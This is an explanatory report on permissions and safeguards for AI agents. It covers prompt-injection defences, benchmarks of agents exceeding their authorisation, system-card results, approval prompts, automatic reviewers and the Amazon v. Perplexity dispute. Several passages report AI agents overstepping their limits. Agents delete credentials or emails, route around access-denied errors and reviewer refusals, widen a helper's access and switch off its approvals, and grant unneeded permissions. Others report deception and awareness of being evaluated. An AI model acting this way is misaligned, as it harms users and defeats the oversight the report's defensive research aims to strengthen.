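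Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data, copying the label to anything derived from the data and checking labels before data leaves. The account number from the supplier's PDF could then go to the bank but not to any other site. SOPGuard, the browser defence that labels text with the website it came from, works this way.

The main difficulty is that nobody can yet trace precisely which inputs affected a language model's output, as a tracking system can in ordinary software. It is therefore safest to assume that every output carries the labels of everything the model has read. After a few steps, all the data has all the labels, and they no longer help distinguish the account number from the payroll file. Security researchers call this label explosion.

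#### Separating reading from acting

Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two systems of this kind, CaMeL and ACE, which plan from the user's request before they read anything else. For the invoice, such a system could work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the owner's request. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
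2. A separate component reads the PDF and returns those two values. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where both values came from and checks the rules before it pays.

If the PDF contains an instruction to forward the owner's mail, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step for forwarding mail. Ordinary software also does the tracking, which reduces label explosion.

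As with PAuth, the PDF can still supply a false account number. A plan made in advance also can't adapt easily. If the supplier's email says invoices are now on a new website, the program has no step for going there, so the owner has to start again or allow a new plan.

### Why these defences suit tool calls better than clicks

CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES, assume that an agent's tools have clear meanings. A call such as `create_payment`, with a payee and an amount, gives the checking software enough information to apply a rule, but a click specifies only screen coordinates, which aren't enough. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that these designs are poorly suited to agents that use computers, browsers and phones through the screen.

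This causes problems for all three defences. Forbidding combinations works best when each ability has its own permission, but permission to control the owner's browser may let an agent read mail, edit documents, open websites and approve requests. Labels lose their value almost immediately, because a screenshot of an inbox contains text from many senders and a single label has to cover all of it.

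Separating reading from acting is even harder. The planning model can't write out the clicks in advance because button positions depend on the page. Some model has to read the screen, including any untrusted text on it, before each click. A system can still fix the general plan in advance, but the model that carries it out remains exposed to that text.

ceLLMate recovers some of the missing meaning by checking the requests that a browser sends to a website. For the rest of the desktop, the best option is often to move the sensitive step to a connector and use the screen only for what remains.

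### Whether models stay within limits that nothing enforces

Without such defences, a limit may be only an instruction. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, for example, keep some of their safety guidance in text files, so its effect depends on how well the model follows it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour directly in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They open with a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and specified in advance what counted as finishing each task and which actions the user hadn't authorised. The agent could take those actions in the test environment, but every task could also be finished without them. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked.

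The team ran each task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 configurations. It was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) as at high effort (19.1 percent). Runs in which the agent completed the task also had almost the same rate as runs overall, at 19.1 percent.

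In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6 percent of runs when the environment contained a malicious instruction, but in 23.5 percent when the pressure came from ordinary circumstances. Defences against prompt injection, such as labels on untrusted text, therefore address only part of the problem. An agent can also exceed its instructions because it is trying too hard to be helpful, and these defences won't stop that.

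Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of runs in which they didn't. The difference remained after the team adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of task. But it doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to recognise.

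The overall rate is probably higher than in everyday use, since the tasks were based on known failures. But the scoring could have missed some overstepping, because it counted only actions listed in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since.

#### What happens when the limits are explicit

In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues tested how much spelling out the limits helps. In one task, an agent has to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of a company's production credentials. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. In the paper's example, three of the four agents also deleted the credentials.

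The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Many scenarios came in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised. On these paired tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1 percent of runs without the statement and in none with it. Clear instructions evidently help, but people rarely list everything an agent shouldn't touch. The team suspects a model given such a list may be matching its wording instead of working out what the user wants.

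The agent program mattered even more than the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asked before continuing, overstepped in only 0.2 to 4.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands but found little difference between agent programs, probably because their agents could ask the user but didn't have to. The benefit in the earlier test therefore probably came from requiring the agent to stop and ask.

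An agent may also stay within its limits only because it can't do what they forbid. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) uses 30 security tasks to distinguish inability from compliance. An agent can reach each task's goal only by breaking the stated limits. It attempts each task with and without those limits, and the run without them shows whether it has the ability.

#### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

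OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains the most relevant figures for computer use. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. There was a safe way to complete each task. OpenAI also tested the models with a confirmation policy, which is on by default for users and tells the model when to stop and ask for approval.

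| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Astra is a large improvement, but the confirmation policy did nothing to stop it from sending out private data, perhaps because a model won't request confirmation for a disclosure it doesn't recognise. Combined permissions make such leaks possible, so an owner shouldn't rely on the policy to prevent them.

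In another test, the models met an obstacle such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64 percent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 percent. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off other safeguards that might have stopped the models. Astra never tried to get around a refusal by Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands in Codex, but Sol tried in 5 percent of runs.

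OpenAI then replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, with simulated responses from the tools. A monitor flagged Astra 34 times for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 times for Sol. These rates are very low, but one of Astra's cases is the kind Parisel's theory describes. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper for routine coding work, and Astra allowed the helper every available action in three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. This gave the helper far more access than its job required, without the user's agreement.

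The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, which OpenAI includes in the card, again show the value of explicit limits. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often went ahead even after its reasoning had addressed its limits. Its reasoning also often raised the possibility that the exercise might be simulated, so Astra's behaviour on real systems could be different.

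Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

#### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help.

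The decision shows that OpenAI considers it serious enough to hold back a model when the model exceeds its task. It also suggests that progress isn't steady, since GPT-6 Astra had improved greatly on its predecessor only weeks earlier. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with the next Astra model in November.

An agent product can switch to a new model while the owner's permissions stay the same. Suppose the bakery's agent can read mail and approve requests, and the only safeguard against an email prompting an approval is that the model refuses to act on it. A new model may be more or less likely to refuse than the old one, so the owner should review such combinations of permissions whenever the model changes.

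## How users see the limits and decide on requests

Even a narrow, properly enforced permission may not protect the bakery owner if the owner doesn't know what it covers or approves every request to go beyond it. Owners need to see what the agent can reach and have a sensible way to decide whether to grant requests for more access. Liang and colleagues include both needs in their taxonomy, under explaining an agent's activities, user control and users' mental models.

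### Showing what the agent can reach

A product can show an agent's access before, during or after a task. For the flour supplier's invoice, the four common displays would look like this:

| Display | What the owner sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| List of permissions | The agent may read mail and control the browser | Which permissions this task needs |
| Plan | The agent will open the mail program and the bank's site | Everything else it can reach |
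| Live indicator | The agent is using the browser now | What it read a minute ago |
| Record | It opened one message and sent one payment | Nothing, but it comes too late to stop the payment |

A list is the only one of the four that covers access the agent isn't using. The dashboard in Sharma and Grossman's AC4A displays active permissions as a tree or as ordinary sentences, and lets the user remove any of them. Commercial products have nothing as complete, so a user might have to check the Mac's privacy settings, the agent's own list of applications, the browser's list of sites and the mail provider's page of connected apps.

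A plan is easier for users to judge than individual steps because it shows what the access is for. Devin, a coding agent, lets the user approve a plan instead of each step. But a plan limits the agent only if software enforces it, as the older version of Claude in Chrome does with its list of sites. Otherwise the plan only describes what the agent is expected to do, and the agent can still open a folder the plan doesn't mention, such as one with payroll records.

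Live indicators, such as the one in the macOS 27.3 beta's menu bar, help a user who is watching. AC4A's prototype goes further by showing the browser page as the agent sees it, with the forbidden parts covered. It can also show the full page, so the user can compare the two and notice, for example, a calendar that should have been hidden from the agent.

AC4A's log records when someone created or removed a permission and which permission allowed or blocked each access. An owner could use it to find permissions that the agent hasn't needed for months. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to whoever authorised it and contest the action afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow this from start to finish.

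### What users think the agent can access

In interviews for *PrivWeb* (2025), which presents a privacy tool for web agents, many participants had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared. Some guessed, without evidence, that the agents uploaded data to cloud servers or used it for training. One thought an agent could "crawl all information" from the browser.

The guess about uploading is correct for any agent whose model runs on a company's servers. The fear about the browser is overstated for an agent confined to a few sites, but close to the truth for one with access to the user's whole signed-in profile. Participants also worried that agents could take their passwords during login. That can happen, but guarding passwords alone isn't enough, because an agent in a signed-in browser can use the accounts without them.

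Experienced users also have gaps in their understanding of agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of the agent's behaviour as partial or absent, whereas 73 percent of survey respondents thought they understood it fully. The survey figure is probably too high, because people tend to overrate their understanding. Interviewees were most confident about output they could inspect and least sure about how the agent used their data, when it decided to ask permission and what its sub-agents were doing.

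People can also be wrong about whether a limit exists. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, observes that the boundary a person relies on may be a rule the model reads on every turn, a sandbox that may not cover a particular folder, or a pattern the person has noticed in the agent's behavior. An owner who has seen the agent ask before every payment may conclude that it can't pay without asking. But if the agent asked only because the model tends to, it might make the next payment without asking.

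Most of this evidence comes from web and coding agents. There is little research on whether users understand a desktop agent that has a signed-in browser, a shell and Full Disk Access, although a mistaken belief about such an agent could do the most harm.

### A prompt for every action

The simplest design is to ask the user each time an agent tries to do something new. The prompt concerns one real action, so the user doesn't have to predict what the agent will need later.

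Asking users for approval works only if the prompt explains what will happen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, found that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on one line, and some ask "Allow this action?" without any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and in 31 of them the user had approved an uninformative prompt. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run anything in the script. A screen agent's prompt could be worse, because "Click at (412, 880)?" doesn't even include a command.

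Even clear prompts lose their effect with repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. Most of the requests are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. The same users don't approve everything, since they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, though some of those rejections must concern the plan's quality rather than its risks.

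Anthropic tested attention to permission prompts more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. During each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

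The testers worked in a test environment, and people might take more care with their own files. That could explain part of the low overall rate, but it less easily explains the decline as sessions went on. The decline also fits self-reports, since a third of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions said they had become less careful with prompts over time. Of the same group, 20.6 percent said they approved requests by default.

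*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar change among people who review code written by agents. Over time, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. An analysis of the effort reviewers put into comments suggested that habit explained the rise better than a justified growth in trust. But 35 percent of the reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably had become stricter. Reviewing finished code also differs from answering a permission prompt.

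### Standing permissions

People who tire of permission prompts often turn them off. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In 80 of the 290 file incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent was running with automatic approval.

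Better rules might solve this, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether ordinary users would write them. In the study, 113 American participants who didn't work in software supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. The day's goals required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven went too far, for instance by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

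One group of users approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Prompt for every action | Model decides which prompts to show | User's own rules |
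|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

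Every action that read private data was unnecessary, so choosing "never" would have blocked them all without affecting the day's work. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known in advance that these actions would be unnecessary, and "ask" must have seemed the cautious choice. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling similarly in control, so a product's satisfaction scores are a poor guide to its safety.

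The result needs some caution because Yan recruited extra people for the third group after random assignment had ended, although the original sample gave a similar result. Only the difference from the first group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also didn't risk their own money or messages. The study doesn't show why people with rules approved more. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests, but Yan didn't test this.

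A rule such as "never delete anything" also depends on software recognising every tool that deletes. In Yan's separate test of a model that sorts tools into such categories, a "never" rule missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked, which is too many for the rule to be the only protection.

Yan suggests that an agent could use repeated decisions to propose narrower rules. If the owner has approved several payments to the flour mill, the agent might offer to allow payments to that account while still asking about new accounts. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. The owner should therefore confirm any such rule, and it should include a maximum amount.

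### Permissions written from a sentence or inferred from the task

AC4A can create a permission from a user's written request. If a user types "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule", a language model uses the calendar's tree of resources to turn the request into read access for July. The user can edit the permission before adding it. AC4A can also infer the necessary permissions from the task itself or from the agent's plan, without a separate request.

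This is much easier than choosing branches of a tree by hand, but ordinary language leaves details out. "July" could mean July 2026 or every July in the calendar. AC4A can express both, so the user has to notice which one the model chose. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the generator but don't report how often it gets permissions wrong or whether users catch the mistakes.

When AC4A blocks an action, it shows which part of the required access is missing. What happens next depends on the mode:

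- **Ask** requests the missing permission from the user.
- **Skip** suggests a way to avoid the blocked resource, or asks the user how to continue.
- **Infer** has a model write the permission, which takes effect only after the user approves it.
- **YOLO** has a model write the permission and activates it at once, so the agent can keep retrying until it succeeds.

Infer is probably the best of these for the bakery owner, who could approve "read the message from the flour mill" without knowing how the mail program organises its resources. But the model that writes the permission is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Sharma and Grossman consider YOLO suitable only for experiments or when a log is enough protection.

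### Predicting the user's answer

A system could also learn how each user decides and answer routine requests for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Participants considered 20 scenarios, such as whether the assistant could share a passport number to book a flight. They could answer always, just once, not this time or never. In a quarter of the scenarios, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

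The team then built a predictor with two parts. One part gave a language model the person's earlier decisions and background, such as age group and trust in AI. The other found people who had made similar decisions, as shops do to recommend products. The test used 7,563 decisions from 181 participants and counted only "always" and "never" answers.

The predictor was right 85.1 percent of the time. It would have granted 15.2 percent of the requests that people had refused, and refused 14.8 percent of those they had granted. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time but covered only 25.9 percent of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

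These figures are less impressive given that people granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 69.3 percent of the time. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, the predictor was right only 66.9 percent of the time, although it would have correctly refused some requests. A history of one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7 percent. Accuracy also varied widely between users. The predictor was right every time for 12.7 percent of them, but only 49 percent of the time for one user whose choices differed a lot from one subject to another.

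More fundamentally, people's decisions are a poor standard for least privilege. Only 3.0 percent of participants never shared data that a task didn't require. When participants wrongly believed that such data was necessary, they shared it 78 percent of the time. A system that predicted their decisions perfectly would repeat these mistakes faster. It might still be useful for music preferences, which most people share readily, but bank details and passwords were among the data people disagreed about most. Participants were also answering questions about an imaginary assistant, and the researchers had first asked them about privacy, which may have made them more careful than usual.

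### Automatic approval by a model

A second model can also judge whether an action is acceptable, without trying to predict the user's answer. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Anthropic made it the default for several plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans.

Anthropic describes how the check works:

1. Claude Code allows low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing inside the project, without consulting the second model.
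2. For anything else, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model reasons about the action more carefully and makes the final decision.
4. If it refuses, Claude looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Like AgenTRIM's second model, it doesn't receive the agent's reasoning. It doesn't receive the text of web pages or files either, so instructions in a malicious invoice can't reach it directly, but it may lack the information to trace an account number to its source.

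Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test with the paid testers. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and missed six that a tester had refused. However, the commands in this test were obviously dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17 percent. It usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it counted "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the change's history.

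Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic commissioned an outside test of prompt injection that included browser tasks. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models with auto mode. But even without it, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the test could show little benefit from auto mode. The test showed a clearer benefit from OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, with which attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83 percent of the time, compared with 19.03 percent with full access.

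These tests make a good case that auto mode is safer than a tired user who clicks "Allow", but not that it is safer than an attentive one. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Most of the evidence concerns coding, where the reviewer sees commands instead of clicks.

### What phone agents do with permission pop-ups

It is riskier to let the agent doing the task answer permission requests itself. *“Allow” to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* tested this with ordinary Android-style pop-ups and no attacker.

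The experiment used Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL. Each model worked through 67 tasks in five apps: Calendar, Clock, Contacts, the music player PiMusic and Zoom. At the third step, a pop-up asked for one permission and gave a reason. The team ran every task four times, with a different level of request each time, for 1,072 trials in total. During a task to set an alarm, the Clock app might ask for:

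- notifications, without which the alarm wouldn't alert the user (necessary)
- location, to update the time zone and show the weather (a minor convenience)
- contacts, to share alarms with friends (irrelevant)
- the microphone, to stop alarms by voice (an excessive risk).

Other apps showed permission pop-ups for files, the calendar, phone calls and text messages. Three experts reviewed the scenarios without seeing the models' answers. In every scenario at the last three levels, at least two of them wanted the agent to refuse or ask the user. They disagreed about one supposedly necessary permission, phone access for looking up a contact.

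All four models granted more than the tasks needed:

| Model | Necessary requests allowed | Unneeded requests allowed | Necessary, with a four-step check | Unneeded, with a four-step check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

Unneeded requests succeeded far more often in some apps than in others. Averaged across the models, the success rate was 66.1 percent in Calendar and 20.8 percent in PiMusic. Gemini allowed every unneeded request in Calendar and Contacts, including microphone access for Calendar.

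Since those apps also had different tasks and pop-ups, the team ran a separate test that changed only the requesting app's name. During a Calendar task, the models granted the request in 26 of 32 trials when it came from Calendar and in none of 32 when it came from PiMusic. During a PiMusic task, they granted it in 9 of 32 trials for Calendar and 12 of 32 for PiMusic. Whether the models favored the built-in app therefore depended on the task they were doing.

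Changing only the task had a similar effect. In one test, the Calendar app requested access to the user's contacts to share playlists, a purpose unrelated to a calendar. The models allowed this in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. In another test, the Contacts app requested access to files. The models allowed this in 9 of 44 trials during a music task and in 49 of 60 during a contacts task. Their decisions seem to have depended more on whether the app matched the task than on whether the task needed the permission.

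Instructions reduced unneeded grants, but they also led to refusals of necessary requests. A reminder to ask whether the task required the permission reduced Gemini's unneeded grants from 69.2 to 22.7 percent, and Gemini still allowed 94.0 percent of necessary requests. With the same reminder, GPT allowed only 34.9 percent of necessary requests. The four-step check in the table stopped nearly all unneeded grants but also most of the necessary ones, which can keep an app from doing its job, as when an alarm app can't send notifications.

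Some results were better in smaller tests but may not be reliable. With a structured check, Doubao allowed all eight necessary Calendar requests in a smaller test, but only 14.3 percent in the full experiment.

The exact rates are weak evidence about current products. The models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may do better. The pop-ups were artificial, and the experiment covered only five apps. The agents also had no way to ask the user a question, so they could refuse a doubtful request but not refer it to the user. The comparisons between apps and tasks are stronger evidence, because they show that agents can answer the same request differently for reasons unrelated to whether the task needs it.

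### Keeping the agent out of decisions about its own access

An agent shouldn't answer requests that would widen its own access. It is trying to finish the task, and "Allow" is usually the quickest way to continue. Approving the pop-ups in the experiment gave the app more access, but the agent can also use whatever the app can now reach. If an injected instruction has misled the agent, its approval offers no protection.

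The operating system or agent program should therefore hold the request for someone other than the agent to decide. Codex, for example, can't approve the Mac's privacy prompts. The same rule should cover less obvious ways to expand access, such as editing a settings file, asking a service for a broader token or giving a helper agent more access than its job requires. Auto mode's default rules block changes to the agent's own permission settings. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the reviewing model stopped it.

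A separate reviewer isn't enough by itself. In a small test for *“Allow” to Achieve*, models with strict instructions to act as independent reviewers rejected all 32 irrelevant requests, but also 28 of 32 necessary ones. The paper suggests automatically approving only well-tested, low-risk cases and sending the rest to the user, though nobody has tested that design on these pop-ups. It would sometimes leave a task waiting until the user returned, but that delay seems worth it when the request is for permission to read text messages.

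### More prompts or better-placed ones

The argument for more prompts is that general rules miss the details of a particular action. In Yan's experiment, the group that saw a prompt for every action blocked more excessive actions than any other group. Some people also want to be asked. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4 percent of practitioners refused to give blanket permission. Even a user who answers prompts carelessly might catch a mistake, and a standing permission removes that chance.

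The argument for fewer prompts is that users pay less attention as prompts accumulate. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test supports this, as does the number of people who eventually switch prompts off. A product with 200 harmless prompts may therefore get less supervision than one with five serious ones. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points in a task to a single one at the end. This is evidence of what people prefer, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they catch.

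Yan's second group is a useful test of better prompt placement. The model removed eight harmless prompts and showed the user every excessive action, which is as good as selection can get. Seeing fewer prompts saved participants time but didn't improve their decisions. They approved 46.1 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3 percent when they saw all 18 prompts.

The two results are compatible. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, whereas Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. Yan's participants probably approved many actions because they looked helpful. For example, 88 percent of the first group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had requested a call. Removing prompts can reduce fatigue, but the remaining prompts also have to make clear that the action wasn't part of the request.

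On balance, fewer prompts seem better, as long as enforced limits replace the prompts that are removed. If the agent can open only one message and visit only the bank's site, it doesn't need to ask before every click. For actions that the user can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, but that wouldn't suit a bank transfer. For the invoice, the owner should get one prompt just before the agent sends the money, showing the payee, the amount and a warning if the account number differs from last month's.

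## Who else can set the limits: app makers, websites, platforms, employers and regulators

Suppose the bakery owner has approved every step of paying the flour supplier, but the bank doesn't want AI agents on its website. The bank runs the computers and may have to deal with a fraudulent payment. Whether the account holder's permission is enough in such a case is still unsettled. Two disputes, one over a shop and one over a phone, have tested this question.

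### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet is a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. It runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in the user's signed-in Amazon account. The Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products couldn't use Amazon's store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what followed. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that, according to Amazon, was designed to get past it. Amazon complained to the chief executive twice in September, sent a formal letter on 31 October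 and sued in November.

Much of the dispute is about the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each website to identify itself. Comet's string didn't show that an agent was active, so Amazon couldn't use it to block the Assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon's first successful block.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

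#### The district court sides with Amazon

Judge Maxine Chesney said at a hearing in March 2026 that the case was close, then granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Private account information then went to Perplexity's servers. Amazon could easily show a loss because its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

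On this view, a customer can't authorise an agent that the shop has refused. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces the reasoning to a 2016 appeal decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a site that combined people's social media contacts and, with its users' consent, had promotional messages sent through Facebook. The court held Power liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

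The injunction never took effect. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, temporary stays held it back while Perplexity appealed.

#### The appeals court asks who did the accessing

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Judge Smith's opinion (2026) rests on the meaning of the word "access" and does not decide whose authorisation counts.

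The argument has three steps:

1. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced it may be.
2. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision, access means entering a computer system or a part of one. Only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, which by itself isn't entry.
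3. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

For the technical description, Smith quoted the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. He added that both parties described the system in much the same way.

Neither side had a precedent that fit the dispute. In *Power Ventures*, the court simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity relied on a case in which a browser extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to its users, but that extension was passive, whereas the Assistant navigates the site.

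Smith also noted that the anti-hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping. The court doubted that Congress intended this.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges doubted how much customers would blame Amazon for an agent they had chosen themselves. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon.

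*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a description of the district court's order as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents. That seems harsh, because Judge Chesney followed the closest precedent. Its facts resemble those of the Comet case, since a company acted through willing users after the site had told it to stop. The appeals court had to distinguish that precedent partly by noting what the earlier judges hadn't discussed.

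#### What Amazon can still do

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers now face agent traffic they cannot bar under any statute. That goes further than the opinion, which covers only two statutes and the facts before the court. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and whether a company might control its agent so closely that the company itself counts as entering a site.

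Where the browser runs could matter a great deal in later cases. Comet runs on the customer's computer, but a cloud browser such as OpenAI's runs on a remote machine that contacts the shop directly. A court might still treat the user as the one accessing the site, but the cloud browser's maker couldn't argue that its computers never contacted the shop's servers.

Smith also noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling helps Amazon in one respect, because if the user is the one who accesses the store, the user is also the one who agreed to its terms. Amazon could close the account of a customer who breaks them, though it would be reluctant to lose many paying customers.

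MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, relying on contract law and its conditions of use. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. This accusation could also affect the hacking claims, because the appeals court had limited its conclusion to the record before it.

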